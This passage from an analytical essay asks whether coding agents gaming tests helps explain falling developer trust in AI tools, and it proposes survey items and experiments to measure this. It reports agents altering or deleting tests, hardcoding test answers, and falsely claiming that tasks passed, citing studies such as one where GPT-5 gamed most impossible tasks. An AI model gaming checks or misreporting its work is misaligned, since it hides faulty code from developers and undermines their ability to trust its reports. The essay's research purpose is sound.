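In the bottom row, the agent fails as many jobs as in the top row, but in two of every 100 jobs it now passes the tests by gaming them instead of failing openly. Since the developer catches only a quarter of the gamed jobs, she knows of nine failures instead of 11, and she may trust the agent more although its code is no better. A model is most likely to game a test when it can't solve the problem, so gaming naturally replaces some open failures.

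Real developers also miss some ordinary errors. The maintainers who reviewed AI changes for METR would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, and most of the faults had nothing to do with gaming. If *c* is the share of ordinary errors that the developer notices, the total becomes *c* × *e* + *d* × *g*. A single trust percentage cannot determine these four unknowns, and it also depends on what the respondent expected.

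The formula also treats a noticed trick as no worse than a noticed bug. If a trick costs as much trust as ten bugs, the gaming in the top row matters as much as all the ordinary errors, because

10 × (2% × ½) = 10%

This is the best defence of the hypothesis because it explains how rare gaming could have a large effect. But the number ten is invented, and no survey has asked developers how much more a trick bothers them than a bug.

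No one has measured *d* in everyday work either. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) comes closest to showing how working programmers judge reward hacking. Three full-stack engineers who use coding agents daily read generated records of coding sessions and marked whether each was realistic, whether it contained reward hacking and, if so, what type and how hard it was to detect.

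The engineers accepted about 81% of the records, and rejected more in categories that depend on judgement. This acceptance rate is weak evidence of how many tricks they would catch at work. They also had a record of the whole session and knew that they were looking for gaming. A developer who skims a finished change has neither advantage and will probably notice less.

Some reward hacking is also hard to tell from error, even after a developer has found the problem. *SpecBench* (2026) has agents build software from a high-level description and lets them run visible tests of individual features. The agents pass these tests at a fairly uniform rate, but the amount of reward hacking varies.

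The tricks range from storing the tests' answers in a lookup table to building features that don't share information with each other. An online shop built the second way might have a basket and a checkout that each pass their tests, although the checkout can't read the basket's contents. *SpecBench* counts this as reward hacking, but the shop's owner and most survey designers would probably call it "almost right, but not quite".

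### Other causes of the fall

Several other things changed between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. The largest change was the addition of people who don't use AI. After accounting for it, a fall of between one and seven points remains unexplained.

Ordinary error explains why many developers distrust AI, but a fall in trust requires either more errors or more attention to them. Models were improving on most coding benchmarks in this period. Developers may still have met more failures, because they gave better tools harder work:

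| | Easy jobs | Failures on easy jobs | Hard jobs | Failures on hard jobs | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 9.5% |
| After | 70% | 4% | 30% | 40% | 14.8% |

The tool in this invented example gets better at both kinds of job, but its user sees 50% more failures. Yepis told Shein that tools often fail to manage the complexity of real coding tasks, and that this is a main reason developers hesitate to adopt them. Stack Overflow's evidence for a decline on complex tasks has the same base problem as the trust figures. Harder tasks remain one of the better explanations, because they fit both the improvement in the models and the growing use of agents. Harder tasks would also produce more gaming.

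Trust could have fallen because expectations rose faster than the tools improved. Yepis told Shein that the fall surprised her, since she would have expected confidence to grow as the tools matured. On the podcast she suggested that experienced developers expect a lot and are easily disappointed, while beginners expect little. In the 2025 survey, 65% of respondents had been coding for more than ten years. LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025) also describes users as becoming more discerning. This explanation is plausible, but expectations were presumably high in 2024 as well, when trust held steady. Stack Overflow didn't ask respondents what they had expected, so its results can't be used to test the explanation.

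Employer pressure has clearer support. Falconer suggested on the podcast that the early users were enthusiasts, whereas many companies now buy a tool and require everyone to use it. Bailey agreed and said he had seen the same reaction among his peers. Reluctant newcomers could by themselves account for the likely four-point fall among users. DORA could test this with its existing data, because it asked respondents to what extent they felt AI use at work was mandatory.

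Fear for jobs grew only slightly. According to Stack Overflow, 68% of respondents did not see AI as a threat to their job in 2024, and 64% did not in 2025. This four-point change is about the same size as the likely fall in trust among users, but fear for jobs wouldn't obviously lower trust. A developer who fears that an agent will replace her presumably thinks it does the work fairly well, so fear is more likely to lower favourability than trust in accuracy, unless respondents use the accuracy question to register a general complaint. TechRadar reports that 17% of respondents in 2026 were concerned that AI might replace them, but this appears to be a different question.

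General unhappiness is a poor explanation for the 2025 decline in trust, because the share of developers who were happy at work rose that year from 20% to 24%. It could matter more in 2026, when the share who were unhappy rose from 28.4% to 32.6%. One engineer told Business Insider that his work had become less fulfilling since he began passing it to agents.

Fatigue with the subject of AI may also have had some effect. Yepis added a question asking for general feedback at the end of the 2025 survey, and many people complained about having to answer so much about AI. Others probably gave up before reaching that question, which could have moved the trust figure in either direction. The share of all respondents who answered the question on AI use had already dropped sharply in 2025, and it fell from 69% to 57% in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on Libnanews, which reports 17,464 answers to that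 question out of 30,903 valid responses. Fatigue may not explain the latest fall, because the 2026 question was about use at work and Stack Overflow may not have shown it to everyone.

### What the surveys have asked about gaming

None of the four survey programmes has published figures on altered tests or false reports of success. Stack Overflow's 2025 list of frustrations did not include either. DORA's 2025 questions about AI covered reliance, trust, effects on productivity and code quality, and how often people used agents. JetBrains asked in 2026 about time spent reviewing and correcting AI output. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey has a new section on trust, but the results @IT reports from it concern the conditions under which people trust AI.

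Sonar's October 2025 survey came closest to measuring reward hacking. In it, 61% of respondents agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. That description fits reward-hacked code and ordinary mistakes equally well, so a developer who agreed could have been thinking of either.

Stack Overflow may already hold some evidence. In its 2025 survey, about 3,650 people wrote in a frustration of their own. Yepis used a language-processing program to sort free-text answers to another question in that survey, about building software from prompts alone. The same method could show how many of the write-ins mention changed tests, deleted tests or agents that wrongly claimed to have finished. The count would be a minimum, because it would miss everyone who had noticed gaming but ticked "almost right" instead.

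### Questions and designs that would separate the causes

A better question would ask what happened and leave the cause to the researchers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) sorts the ways in which agents can game software tasks, and some of its types translate into plain language. A survey could ask agent users how often in the past month they had found that an agent had done each of these things:

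| Item | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| Changed, skipped or deleted a test without being asked to | Possible tampering with tests |
| Wrote code that worked only for the cases in the tests | Fitting code to visible tests |
| Reported that a task was finished or that tests had passed when this was untrue | False claim of success |
| Misunderstood the request or missed a rule of the project | Ordinary error |
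| Built parts that worked separately but not together | Either gaming or ordinary error |

The answer options should include "I don't check for this", because otherwise a person who never looks at the tests and a person who looks and finds nothing wrong would both answer "never". The survey should also ask roughly how many jobs the respondent gave to agents, so that three incidents in ten jobs don't count the same as three in a thousand.

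An agent sometimes has a good reason to change a test, such as when the test is wrong or applies only to an operating system that the program no longer supports. *The Verification Horizon* warns that researchers must distinguish these legitimate changes from gaming, so a follow-up question should ask whether the change was justified. The paper also describes agents that reason about hidden tests or how the grader works, which no survey item could cover because it shows only in the model's reasoning.

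Stack Overflow could make its trust figures comparable from year to year with little effort. It could publish them separately for daily users, less frequent users and people who don't use AI, and keep those groups the same each year. When it changes a question, it could show the old wording to a random half of respondents and the new wording to the rest. With 17,464 respondents, as in 2026, each half would have about 8,700 people, and random variation would be only about one percentage point. Had the company done this in 2026, it could have reported whether the overall trust rating rose or fell while still introducing its new questions.

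Surveying the same people repeatedly would show who changed their minds, and the rival explanations predict different patterns in such a group. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow removes identifying information from the answers it publishes, so outsiders can't match a 2025 respondent with the same person in 2026. Stack Overflow could follow the same people by asking volunteers for permission to email them again, which would also reach those who had stopped visiting the site.

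| Cause | Where trust should fall |
|---|---|
| Test gaming | Among people who found altered tests or false claims of success, more than among those who found only bugs |
| Ordinary error on harder tasks | Among people who moved on to harder jobs, whether or not agents had tests to run |
| High expectations | Among people who predicted the best results, even if few of their jobs failed |
| Employer pressure | Among people whose employer began to require AI |
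| Fear for jobs | In favourability more than in trust in accuracy |
| Who still answers | In the yearly average, but not among the individuals |

The group would have to be large because few participants may notice gaming. Suppose 60% of 2,000 participants use agents and a tenth of those notice gaming during the year. That leaves 120 people, and their trust percentage would be accurate only to within about nine points. The survey could not detect a four-point effect, but it could detect the effect the hypothesis requires, in which most of those people lose trust.

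Even a repeated survey records only the gaming that people notice. To estimate what they miss, researchers would have to compare developers' answers with the code. With consent, they could sample an agent's changes from a company's records, have reviewers inspect them closely, and then ask the developers who approved the changes what they had noticed. If reviewers identified eight gamed changes and the developers had noticed two, *d* would be about a quarter. Some companies have more than enough agent changes to sample. Libnanews reports that Uber attributes over 70% of its change requests to agents.

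Only an experiment could show that gaming itself lowers trust. Both groups would need to use the same model, since different models would also differ in ability. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 gamed 54% of one set of impossible tasks, but 9% when it could stop and ask for a person to step in. A company could give a random half of its developers an agent with that option, give the others the same agent without it, and ask both groups after three months how much they trust it.

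An agent that is honest about its failures might get a lower trust score than one that games the tests. If an agent fails 12 jobs in every 100, eight through ordinary error and four by gaming the tests, and the developer notices all the ordinary errors but only one of the gamed jobs, she knows of nine failures. If the agent instead stops and asks for help on the four jobs it would have gamed, she knows of all 12 and might trust it less, even though gaming no longer hides faulty code from her. The researchers would therefore need to inspect the code from both groups to see which group's trust better matched the agent's actual reliability.
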